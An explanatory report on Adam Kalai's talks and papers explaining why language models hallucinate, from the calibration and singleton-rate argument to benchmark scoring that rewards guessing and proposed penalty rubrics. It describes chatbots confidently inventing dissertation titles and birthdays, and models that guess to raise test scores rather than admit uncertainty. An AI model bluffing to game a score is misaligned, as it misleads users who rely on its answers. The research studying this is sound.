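# Adam Tauman Kalai's talks and interviews on hallucination, calibration and trustworthy language models

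## Who is Adam Kalai, and where has Kalai spoken about hallucination?

Adam Tauman Kalai is a computer scientist who works on machine learning theory, algorithmic fairness and artificial intelligence (AI) safety. Since 2024 he has lectured on hallucination, in which language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce plausible but false statements. He argues on statistical grounds that the first stage of training pushes a model towards such errors even if everything in its training text is true. He says later training fails to remove them because the tests developers use to rank models reward guessing over answering "I don't know".

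Kalai earned a bachelor's degree at Harvard and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then was an assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and at Georgia Tech. According to his website, he worked at Microsoft Research New England from the lab's founding in 2008 to 2023. The projects he lists from those years include code generation, game theory, crowdsourcing, computer humour and translating whale communication.

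Two parts of Kalai's career matter for the talks, learning theory and fairness. Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a program can learn from a limited sample of data and how often it must err. Kalai has chaired or co-chaired the field's conference, COLT, and he uses the theory to explain hallucination. In his account, a false statement about an obscure fact is the kind of mistake any learner makes when the data contain no pattern to learn. His work on fairness concerns whether a system treats different groups of people equally well. He continued that work at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, where he described his job as research on "safe and ethical AI".

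Kalai has since left OpenAI and co-founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit for AI safety research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. His co-founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. According to RESI, Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start the institute, but it gives no date. He probably moved between January 2026, when FAR.AI last updated its profile *Adam Kalai*, which still places him at OpenAI, and 13 November 2026, when Georgia Tech's news story *The Mathematics of AI Safety* placed him at RESI. Kalai's own website lists a paper from 2026 but still gives OpenAI as his employer. The organisers of his talks up to the end of 2025 all introduced him as a researcher at OpenAI, which sells a chatbot of the kind whose faults he was discussing.

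### The dissertation question

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots on 9 May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. None of the chatbots searched the web.

| Source of the answer | Title | University and year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
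| DeepSeek (R1) | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT, 2007 |
| The dissertation itself | "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" | Carnegie Mellon, 2001 |

All three answers are hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods. Any of the titles could belong to a learning theorist of Kalai's generation, and ChatGPT named the right university and missed the year by one. A spelling mistake is also an error, but nobody would call it a hallucination. The invented titles are called "extrinsic" hallucinations because they contradict the outside world, whereas an "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the user's prompt. For example, when Kalai and his co-authors asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, a DeepSeek model answered two or three in ten separate trials.

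Each chatbot could have answered "I don't know", a response called an abstention, which Kalai's papers and slides shorten to IDK. An abstention would not have supplied the title, but it would have avoided a false answer. Models do not always abstain when asked to. In another test, the researchers asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

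The way developers build a chatbot may help explain the invented titles. They first pretrain a model to predict text from a very large corpus, which produces a base model. The corpus contains enough dissertation titles for the model to learn what one in machine learning sounds like, but perhaps only a mention or two of Kalai's, or none. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which is further training, for example with human feedback. They often use this stage to reduce hallucination, and a model could learn here to answer IDK to a question about an obscure dissertation. All three chatbots still named a title after post-training.

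Kalai's first talks were about calibration. A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often the things it assigns them to are true or occur. For example, a model might be asked the dissertation question about a thousand little-known researchers and, for each one, find ten titles equally likely, one of which is right. If it gives each title a probability of 10%, it is perfectly calibrated, because a tenth of those titles are correct. But if it has to name a title and picks one according to those probabilities, it will be wrong nine times in ten. A well-calibrated model can therefore hallucinate often if it always answers. If it can abstain, the same probabilities are useful because they show that a guess would probably be wrong.

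A benchmark is a standard set of questions that developers use to score and rank models. Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If the title of Kalai's dissertation were a question on such a test, the three invented titles and IDK would all score zero, while a lucky guess would score one. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai's later talks are largely about this incentive to guess.

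The dissertation story in OpenAI's blog post of 5 September about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), differs from the one in the paper. In the blog post, a single "widely used chatbot" gives three different titles, all wrong. Both may well have happened, but they support somewhat different conclusions. One wrong answer from each of three companies' models, as in the paper, suggests a fault common to the industry, while three different answers from one model suggest that it is guessing, since at most one could be right. Ha's (2025) TechCrunch article on the research, *Are bad incentives to blame for AI hallucinations?*, used the blog's version.

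### The 2024 talks: calibration

Kalai gave a talk called "When calibration goes awry: hallucination in language models" at least three times. In the online abstract for the version given at COLT on 30 June 2024, Kalai argues that pretraining naturally encourages calibration, and that calibration leads to hallucinations of a certain type. The number of these hallucinations depends on the subject matter through the Good–Turing estimator, a classic statistical tool that uses the number of items seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen.

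The abstract also discusses invented references to papers, which are among the most notorious hallucinations. Published papers tend to appear in more than one place, so the Good–Turing estimate for references is small, and the 2024 argument gives little reason why a model should have to make them up. Kalai calls this interesting and says that the analysis suggests ways to reduce hallucination. The finding also leaves room for a second cause, and Kalai proposes a possible one in the later talks.

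Kalai also gave the talk, *When calibration goes awry*, in Toronto, where the University of Toronto's listing described him as an OpenAI researcher working on AI safety and ethics. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology and society, hosted the event, and Nisarg Shah moderated. The institute's announcement scheduled 45 minutes for the talk, followed by open discussion, and said that a recording would go online. Kalai gave a third version at the Simons Institute, as part of a series on "Emerging Generalization Settings", and an hour-long video of it is on YouTube. Class Central, a catalogue of online courses, lists this version with a nearly identical summary but no lecture date. The video is the most useful of the three records because Kalai explains the argument at length in his own words.

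All three talks are based on "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", a paper Kalai wrote with the Georgia Tech computer scientist Santosh Vempala and presented in 2024 at STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing. Kalai was at OpenAI by the time he gave the talks, but he notes in the abstracts that he did the work at Microsoft.

### The 2025 and 2026 talks: the scoring of tests

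By the autumn of 2025, Kalai's talk had a new title, "Why Language Models Hallucinate", and a broader argument. It followed the paper of the same name, dated 4 September 2025, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI. The new result includes the older one as a special case. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 paper left out prompts, post-training and "I don't know" (IDK) responses. The last omission matters most, because a theory in which models cannot abstain cannot explain why chatbots so rarely do so.

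Kalai seems to have first given the new talk at the Fields Institute in Toronto, at a symposium in honour of Mark Braverman, a theoretical computer scientist. The programme for 23 to 26 September (Fields Institute, 2025) lists "Adam Kalai, OpenAI" at 15:30 on the third day, 25 September. The institute's abstract for *Why Language Models Hallucinate* doesn't name the speaker, but it lists Nachum, Vempala and Zhang as collaborators, which leaves Kalai, the fourth author, as the speaker. At the end of the abstract, the speaker promises to discuss problems in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend) that he hopes Braverman will take up.

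On 4 November 2025 Kalai spoke in a two-hour slot at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) seminar on machine learning and cryptography. According to MIT CSAIL's abstract for the talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a pretrained model that cannot tell a false statement from a true one may produce the false one. Benchmarks then encourage guessing, because most of them penalise expressing uncertainty. The proposed remedy is to revise existing benchmarks so that a model gains by abstaining when it should. MIT lists the hosts by first name only, but "Shafi" and "Vinod" are very likely Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, with whom Kalai later founded RESI.

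He gave the talk again in Jerusalem on 28 December, to a research group on the accountability of technology. The abstract for the Hebrew University's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) is almost word for word the one from MIT. Between the MIT and Jerusalem talks, there was a tutorial on 2 December at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The slides for *Human-AI Alignment*, by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), list Kalai for a 35-minute part called "Evaluation and Oversight". That title would suit the argument about benchmarks but does not mention hallucination, so the tutorial may not belong on the list.

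The most detailed written account of Kalai's teaching comes from a lecture on 5 March 2026, the ninth in an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning. Two students, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), took the official notes, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, which cite slides by Kalai and his three co-authors. The lecture covered why hallucinations arise, why they persist, and how to correct the incentives. The last part included open rubrics, which are scoring rules that specify the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. The notes are valuable for the order of the argument and for the proofs, but the wording is the students'. For instance, the students define a hallucination as false information that a language model outputs, while the published work also requires it to be plausible.

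The slides are titled "Aligning hallucination incentives", and the final version of the paper, published in *Nature* on 28 May 2026, also put more emphasis on incentives. The 2025 title was a question about why models hallucinate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) blame the tests in the title itself, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Calibration is still part of the argument, but it is now a step in the account of pretraining rather than the main topic. The change is partly due to a different audience. Learning theorists at COLT could be expected to care about an estimator for its own sake, whereas a proposal to change how benchmarks are scored needs support from the people who build models and run leaderboards.

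### Interviews and press coverage

Kalai appears much less often in interviews than in talks. In the University of California San Diego's video *A Career in Computer Science and AI with Adam Kalai*, he talks to one of the university's professors about his career. The video's undated description mentions algorithmic fairness, bias in machine learning and collaboration between people and AI, but not hallucination.

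Two recordings that look like Kalai's are by his co-author, Vempala. The first is a talk with a transcript that shares the paper's title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Vempala opens it by telling the audience not to believe a word of it. The second is a public discussion of the paper with Vempala as the guest, hosted by Arize, a company that makes tools for AI engineers. Both are good introductions to the joint work, but the jokes and emphasis are Vempala's.

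Most press coverage paraphrases the paper or OpenAI's blog post. An exception is *From Socrates to ChatGPT*, a Georgia Tech news story from October 2025, in which Kalai explains the argument with two kinds of fact. He says models tend not to hallucinate about country capitals, because these appear many times in the training data. The birthday of somebody's pet may appear only once, and a pretrained model will hallucinate about it. He thinks pretraining makes such errors hard to avoid, but that developers could fix them, because post-training "can and should teach the model not to guess randomly" on such facts.

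Reporters have not always distinguished between the two. Ha wrote in TechCrunch that hallucination is a problem that "will never be completely eliminated", and presented this as OpenAI's own admission. But the blog post lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception, because a model can abstain. McKay, in *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI*, reports the argument about benchmarks accurately but wrongly calls Vempala an OpenAI scientist. The story in *Science*, whose opening sciencehabit posted to Slashdot as *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*, came closer. It says that even flawless training data cannot make a model all-knowing, but that hallucinations are still not inevitable. However, it too attributes the argument to "the researchers" as a group, and the only person quoted in the opening is an outside critic.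 Georgia Tech's story of November 2026 quotes Vempala but not Kalai.

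## Why would a model trained only on true text state falsehoods?

Kalai begins his account of pretraining by contrasting grammar with birthdays. A program that has processed enough English can apply its grammatical patterns to new sentences, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a list of a million people's birthdays gives no clue to anyone else's. In the March 2026 lecture that Horokh and Rizzo wrote up, Kalai expressed the difference through the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. The larger it is, the more data a learner may need. Grammar has a short description and a low VC dimension. The dimension for birthdays is very large because any person could have any birthday.

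One example from the lecture shows both kinds of error. When asked what "PGGB" stands for, the model Claude Sonnet 4 answered "Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E)", which does not fit the letters, and "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which fits the letters but does not exist.

Kalai argues that a model would state falsehoods even if its training text contained no errors, so bad data cannot be the only cause. Real text contains plenty of errors, and models repeat some of them. He expects these errors to raise the hallucination rate.

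### Telling true statements from false ones

The next step is to compare producing true statements with recognising them. Kalai had presented this version of the argument by 30 April 2025, four months before the paper, in a Berkeley talk listed as Bay Area Science's *Misclassification* (2025).

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| their sizes. The training text comes from a distribution p that gives no probability to E. The base model learns a distribution p̂, and its hallucination rate is the total probability p̂ gives to E.

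Now imagine a test in which half the examples come from p and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The task is to say which are valid. Any language model can serve as the classifier: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise call it an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that for every base model

hallucination rate ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

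The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements the classifier accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

The classifier can err by accepting false statements or by rejecting true ones. Each false statement it accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so if it accepts 5% of E, the model produces those falsehoods at least 5% of the time. Suppose the classifier also rejects true statements that make up 20% of the training distribution. If δ is zero, 20% of the model's output also falls below the threshold. Very little of that output can be true, because there are only |V| true statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake can occur on only half of the test.

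|V|/|E| is small when false statements far outnumber true ones, as with a person's birthday, where one date is right and 364 are wrong. For true-or-false questions, |V|/|E| is large and the bound is useless, so the 2025 paper has a separate theorem for multiple choice.

The bound is easier to check in an invented world of 1,000 people, whose birthdays appear equally often in the training distribution. The training sample covers 800 of these people. There are 1,000 true birthday statements and 364,000 false ones. An IDK response also counts as valid, although nobody in this world writes one.

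| Model | Hallucination rate | 2 × classification error | δ | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the 800 birthdays it has seen, guesses the other 200 | 19.9% | 20% | 0 | 19.7% |
| Matches the training distribution perfectly | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Always says IDK | 0 | 100% | 100% | none |
| Repeats only the 800 birthdays it has seen | 0 | 20% | 20% | none |
| States the 800, says IDK for the other 200 | 0 | 20% | 20% | none |

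The guessing model's error rate is barely above the minimum the theorem requires. The theorem doesn't require any errors from a model that always outputs IDK, because its classification error and its miscalibration cancel out. The model in the last row is the one most users would want, but it is also miscalibrated, since it outputs IDK where the training text would have had a birthday. Here δ compares a model's output with what people wrote, so a model can score badly on it and still have confidence estimates that closely match how often it is right.

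The students' notes state the theorem correctly but make a mistake in one of their test cases. They describe a model that outputs a random element of "V, the training data", and conclude that it never hallucinates and has a δ of zero. But V contains every valid statement, including those missing from the training sample. A model that repeats only its training sample has a δ of 20%, as shown in the fourth row. The difference matters because the theorem rules out a calibrated model that learns only from a sample and never gets a birthday wrong.

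### Why pretraining makes δ small

Pretraining tends not to produce abstaining models like the one in the last row, because it minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x drawn from p. This loss is high when the model gives real text a low probability. The abstaining model gives zero probability to 200 true birthdays that occur in the training distribution, so its loss is infinite.

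Kalai's general argument is about rescaling. Take any model, multiply the probability of every statement in A by 1 + α, and then shrink everything so that the total is 1 again. The loss changes by

log(1 + α·p̂(A)) − p(A)·log(1 + α)

At α = 0 the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), whose absolute value is δ. So if δ is not zero, a small rescaling in one direction or the other reduces the loss, and training is not finished. Suppose A makes up 80% of the training distribution and the model gives it 90%. Multiplying the probabilities in A by 4/9 and renormalising restores the 80% share and lowers the loss by about 0.04. The students' derivation matches the one in the paper.

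The argument applies only to a model flexible enough to make such an adjustment. It also concerns the loss over the whole distribution p, since a model that had memorised its sample could do very well on the sample and terribly on p. But calibration in this sense is a weak condition, because even a model that has learned nothing and assigns the same probability to every statement in V and E has a δ of zero.

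*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) reprints evidence from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. This is suggestive, but as Kalai and Vempala point out, calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from the calibration of free text that their theorem is about.

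Kalai and his co-authors don't think next-word prediction is the root of the problem, though it is a popular explanation because a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with some date. They point out that any distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities. Their bound would apply equally to a model that produced whole documents at once.

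### Facts that appear once

To predict an error rate from the bound, Kalai estimates how much the model has never seen. His estimate is the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training sample divided by the sample size. If 2,000 of 10,000 sampled birthday statements are about people who appear only once, the singleton rate is 20%, and a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

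The singleton rate is the chance that a statement drawn at random from the sample contains a fact that appears nowhere else in it. The next statement to arrive will be much like the one drawn, so the singleton rate also estimates the chance that its fact will be new. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing. If the new fact is a birthday, the model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it correctly.

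So the errors need not fall on the singletons. Kalai simplifies when he says a model will hallucinate about a pet's birthday that appears only once, since a model could memorise that birthday and still make all its errors on pets that never appear in its training text. The 20% is also an average over questions asked as often as they appear in the training text, so someone who asks only about obscure people should expect a much higher error rate.

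The precise theorem subtracts a few terms. With at least 99% probability, for birthdays in a fixed format,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the sample size. With N at 10,000, the third term is about 0.90, so the theorem guarantees nothing in the example above, and the 20% is only an estimate. With a billion statements and the same singleton rate, the term falls to about 0.005 and the guaranteed minimum is roughly 19%, less δ. Kalai and his co-authors also describe an efficient algorithm that is perfectly calibrated and errs at about the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum that holds in general.

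The students' notes shorten this to the singleton rate minus a "small term", for any algorithm. That hides δ, which isn't small for every algorithm. Without δ, the statement would be false for a model that always says IDK.

The 2024 lectures used an earlier form of the result, in which each document contains at most one fact and the theorem subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 0.82, which cancels most of the bound. The theorem works better for facts with a vast number of false alternatives, such as Kalai and Vempala's example of a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. If half of all such posts appear exactly once, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it reports.

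Kalai and Vempala think many facts can appear only once even in a corpus the size of the web, partly because developers remove duplicates and partly because, in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the sample grows. They mention the minutes of public meetings as a likely source of such facts.

### Why invented references need another explanation

Kalai noted in the 2024 talks that this reasoning does not account for invented references. Even an uncited paper tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes, so few references should be singletons, except those to papers published in the last day or so.

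Base models may invent references because their capacity is limited. A model may have more parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) than there are articles in the world, but those parameters also have to store everything else. Kalai and Vempala suggest letting the model look up facts in a database as it writes, which could help even if the database came entirely from the training text.

The 2025 bound holds whatever makes the classification hard, so it covers such causes too. One is a model unsuited to the task. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model cannot tell whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind" when the "she" or "he" came earlier in the sentence. On an even mix of the two, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has seen. Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" seems to be a similar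 problem. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got the count right by spelling the word out first. A better model can help in these cases, but it would not help with a stranger's birthday.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Whether hallucination is inevitable depends on the model. The title of the 2024 paper, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", refers only to calibrated models, and Kalai and Vempala write in the introduction that the result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". A year later, Kalai and his co-authors titled a passage "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". As a counterexample to the claim that all models must hallucinate, they describe a system that never does, because it uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says IDK to everything else.

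Many readers wrongly concluded that hallucinations are inevitable. In September 2025 Computerworld ran a story by Gyana Swain headlined "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws". An Illinois Tech library guide, *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, lists both the story and the paper in its notes and treats inevitability as settled. A heise online news story, *OpenAI Paper*, attributes the same view to OpenAI's blog post and quotes its passage on rare facts that no pattern can predict. But that passage describes pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues go on to say in the post that later stages should ideally remove such errors. They do accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could find, but a model that can't answer can still abstain.

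Kalai's co-author Vempala also told Georgia Tech in November 2026 that "hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset", adding that a model will sometimes "have to guess". But in a talk published in December 2025 on his work with Kalai and colleagues, he said that post-training could reduce hallucination "all the way down to zero in principle". The two remarks are compatible if the first is only about models straight after pretraining, which are still calibrated and don't routinely abstain. If the first remark is about all language models, it is wrong by his own account.

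A calibrated base model must hallucinate about arbitrary facts it has not seen. A language model can avoid these errors by abstaining often enough, but it is then no longer calibrated to its training text. The mathematics does not support the headline claim that no future chatbot could be free of hallucinations. The database with a calculator shows that a system can avoid hallucinating entirely, but it gives little indication of how many questions a useful general assistant would have to decline to do the same.

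### Would giving up calibration be enough?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model can avoid hallucination just by being uncalibrated. Using the 2024 framework, they define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. They prove that a model with a nonzero innovation rate almost certainly has some chance of hallucinating, whether or not it is calibrated.

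Their proof relies on two assumptions from the 2024 paper: that there are at most K facts, far fewer than the number of unseen statements, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Any unseen statement the model might produce then has a tiny chance of being true, at most K divided by the number of unseen statements. Miscalibration is therefore not enough to prevent falsehoods, and a model can reliably avoid them only if it keeps to what it has seen. This fits the invented world above, provided IDK counts as something the model has seen. Both of the models there that stated the 800 birthdays and never erred had added no new claims about anyone.

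Das and Srivastava also point out that the 2024 framework defines a fact as any statement that has some probability in the document distribution, and everything else as a hallucination. If the documents are Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala had said that this definition simplified the notation and that they could drop it without changing the results. In the 2025 theorem, the set of valid statements, V, can be any set that includes everything in the training distribution, so a true statement nobody has written down can still be valid.

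The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is more restrictive. It is reasonable for statements about what strangers ate for lunch, but false for arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala give the example 17 < 124398, which may never have appeared in print, though anyone who can count can tell that it is true. They leave such systematic facts out of their theorem. The result on innovation has the same limit, so it does not show that a model must be wrong whenever it says something new.

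The experiments in the paper are small. In one, Das and Srivastava used 2,350 customer reviews to train simple models that predict each word from up to six previous ones. People and four language models then judged whether the output could be a review, and the share that failed closely followed the innovation rate. But this tests whether a text sounds like a review, not whether it is true. In the other experiment, which used invented biographical records, the two rates were identical, as the researchers say one might have expected.

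They also note that their models get no feedback about truth. If someone checks a model's statements and developers retrain it on the results, the model may be able to go beyond its training data with fewer falsehoods.

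## Why do models keep guessing after further training, and how would Kalai change the scoring?

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but chatbots still guess. Kalai's explanation is that developers judge them by exams. Students who are stuck on a question often guess, which makes sense if a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. Most benchmarks score answers the same way.

### Why guessing pays

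When a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", even a blind guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses will get about ten points, compared with zero for one that abstains. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. The proof, which they call trivial, also applies to models that can search the web, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search turns up nothing.

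They then checked how ten popular benchmarks score an IDK. Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest level of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades each response from 1 to 10. An IDK can earn some credit, but the grading instructions suggest it may score below a "fair" response that contains hallucinations. Four of the ten, including WildBench, use language models for grading, so a confident bluff may sometimes pass as correct.

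In OpenAI's blog post, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last two rows below follow from the first three.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% | 22% |
| Error rate | 75% | 26% |
| Abstention rate | 1% | 52% |
| Share right when it answers | 24% | 46% |
| Score if each error costs one point | −51 | −4 |

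The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy than the newer model because it answers almost every question, but about three-quarters of its answers are false. The newer model declines more than half of the questions and makes about a third as many errors. It would have scored higher than o4-mini if each wrong answer had lost just a twentieth of a point.

The comparison also counts a little against Kalai's argument. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on this test than the older o4-mini, so accuracy scores don't decide everything. The two models probably differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess, so the figures can't show that scoring made o4-mini guess. The case in the 2025 paper rests on the incentive, not on an experiment that trained the same model under two scoring rules, so the incentive is certain but its size is unknown.

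Still, it would explain why developers don't make more use of existing ways to reduce hallucination, such as training on human feedback, or asking a model related questions and checking whether its answers are consistent. A method that makes a model abstain more often will usually lower its leaderboard scores. Kalai and his co-authors expect that better scoring would lead more developers to adopt such methods, including old ones.

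### Putting the penalty in the prompt

Kalai's proposal is to take points off for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. The test sets a confidence threshold t, and the prompt says that a right answer earns 1 point, an IDK earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability q of being right then expects to score

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t, so a model that wants the best score should answer only when it is more than t confident.

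| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (most current benchmarks) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. If a model is 60% sure, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. If it is 80% sure, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty at 75% as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of about 67%. Partial credit for abstaining could replace the penalty. Scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 for a right answer, an IDK and a wrong answer create the same incentives as +1, 0 and −3.

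Exams for people have long done this. Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the American AMC mathematics contests, and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE. The instructions state the rule, so candidates can work out when a guess is worth making.

Some AI developers have also started to subtract points for wrong answers. In their notes on Kalai's March 2026 lecture, Horokh and Rizzo mention that Anthropic used a score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. This is the 50% row of the table, so a guess that is 60% likely to be right still gains points on average. (Horokh and Rizzo refer to a model with more than 50% accuracy, but the threshold applies to the model's confidence on each question.) A single fixed penalty also treats all errors alike. In the lecture's example, getting an elevator's capacity wrong is much worse than getting an acronym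 wrong. The stakes can also vary for the same fact. A wrong birthday is usually harmless, but it could be serious if a hospital uses it to check that a patient is getting the right treatment.

Kalai wants the prompt to state the penalty for a wrong answer, which makes the scoring an open rubric. He doesn't try to find the right penalty for every question, since that would depend on the application and the user. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often will do better under a light one and a model that often abstains will do better under a heavy one, and developers will argue about which penalty is correct. If the prompt states the penalty, a model can adjust to it, and the same model could come first whatever the penalty is. The penalty could then be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, and the test would still be fair. Most earlier tests with penalties didn't state them in the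 prompt, though Kalai and colleagues credit Wu and colleagues (2025) with doing so.

The test has to set the threshold. The students' notes instead describe it as a confidence level that the model itself outputs, which would not work. A right answer earns 1 point whatever the level, so a model could always state a confidence of zero and guess without any risk.

Testers can also vary the threshold to check how honest a model is about uncertainty. They can ask the same questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and see whether the model answers fewer questions as the threshold rises and whether the share of its answers that are right exceeds each threshold. Kalai and his co-authors call this behavioural calibration. The model never has to state a probability, which they think could sound unnatural in conversation, and testers don't have to add up its probabilities over every wording of the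 same answer.

Kalai and colleagues want to put these rubrics into the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, where a model has to fix software and abstaining would presumably mean submitting no fix. Good tests for hallucination already exist, but a developer who does well on one of them can still lose on hundreds of others that reward guessing. They contrast this with some models' habit of opening responses with "Certainly". One new test was enough to stop that habit because dropping the word didn't lower a model's score on other tests, whereas abstaining more often does.

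### The ask-twice experiment

In the March 2026 lecture, nearly three months before the *Nature* paper came out, Kalai presented a simple test of the idea. A model answers each question twice. If it judges that the two answers agree, it gives the first one, and otherwise it says IDK. Kalai and his co-authors tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more and hallucinated less, but their accuracy also fell.

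They then told the models in the prompt that abstaining would earn partial credit, and all four abstained more often. Asking twice, a method for reducing hallucination, raised the net score under the open rubric but lowered it under the usual closed one, so whether the method helps or hurts a developer depends only on how the benchmark is scored.

Much of this follows from arithmetic. Asking twice can withhold an answer but can't correct one, so accuracy can't rise except by chance. The gain under the open rubric is nearly as predictable if the threshold is 50% or more. When two answers to a question disagree, at most one is right, and coming first doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. The first answer therefore has at most a 50% chance of being right, and withholding it can't lower the expected score. The method could lose points when a model answers once and abstains once, since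 the withheld answer might well have been correct.

All four models abstained more when the prompt gave them a reason to, which is the more informative result. They had evidently been answering some questions they could have declined. But nobody retrained a model in this experiment, so it doesn't show how developers would respond if leaderboards adopted open rubrics, or how much less a model trained under them would hallucinate. Asking twice would also miss any error that a model makes consistently, and it needs at least twice as much computation. These weaknesses matter less because Kalai offers the method mainly to illustrate how the scoring affects it.

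### Confidence, and what counts as an error

A model may misjudge how likely it is to be right. Suppose it thinks it is 80% sure when it is right only 60% of the time. At a threshold of 75%, it will keep answering, expecting to gain 0.2 points per question but losing 0.6 on average, so the penalty would reveal its overconfidence without correcting it.

Kalai and colleagues reply in the blog post that it can be easier for a model to recognise its limits than to answer correctly. A small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with some Māori has to judge whether it has enough to answer. This is reassuring about the easy cases, but most of the errors that matter probably occur when a model has partial knowledge. The 2025 paper also cites research in which models' internal activity helped to predict whether their answers were true, so models seem to have at least some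 of the information they need. But the decline in GPT-4's calibration after post-training suggests that developers may have to protect this information as well as reward its use. Kalai and his co-authors leave open whether existing models are behaviourally calibrated.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concedes that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" (IDK) are crude categories. A biography with one wrong date is not as bad as one that is wrong throughout, and a model can show doubt by leaving out a detail or asking what the user meant. Sometimes the prompt doesn't settle what the right answer is, as when someone asks about phones and means landlines. The paper argues that three categories are still better than two, because a benchmark with only "right" and "wrong" has no place for an IDK.

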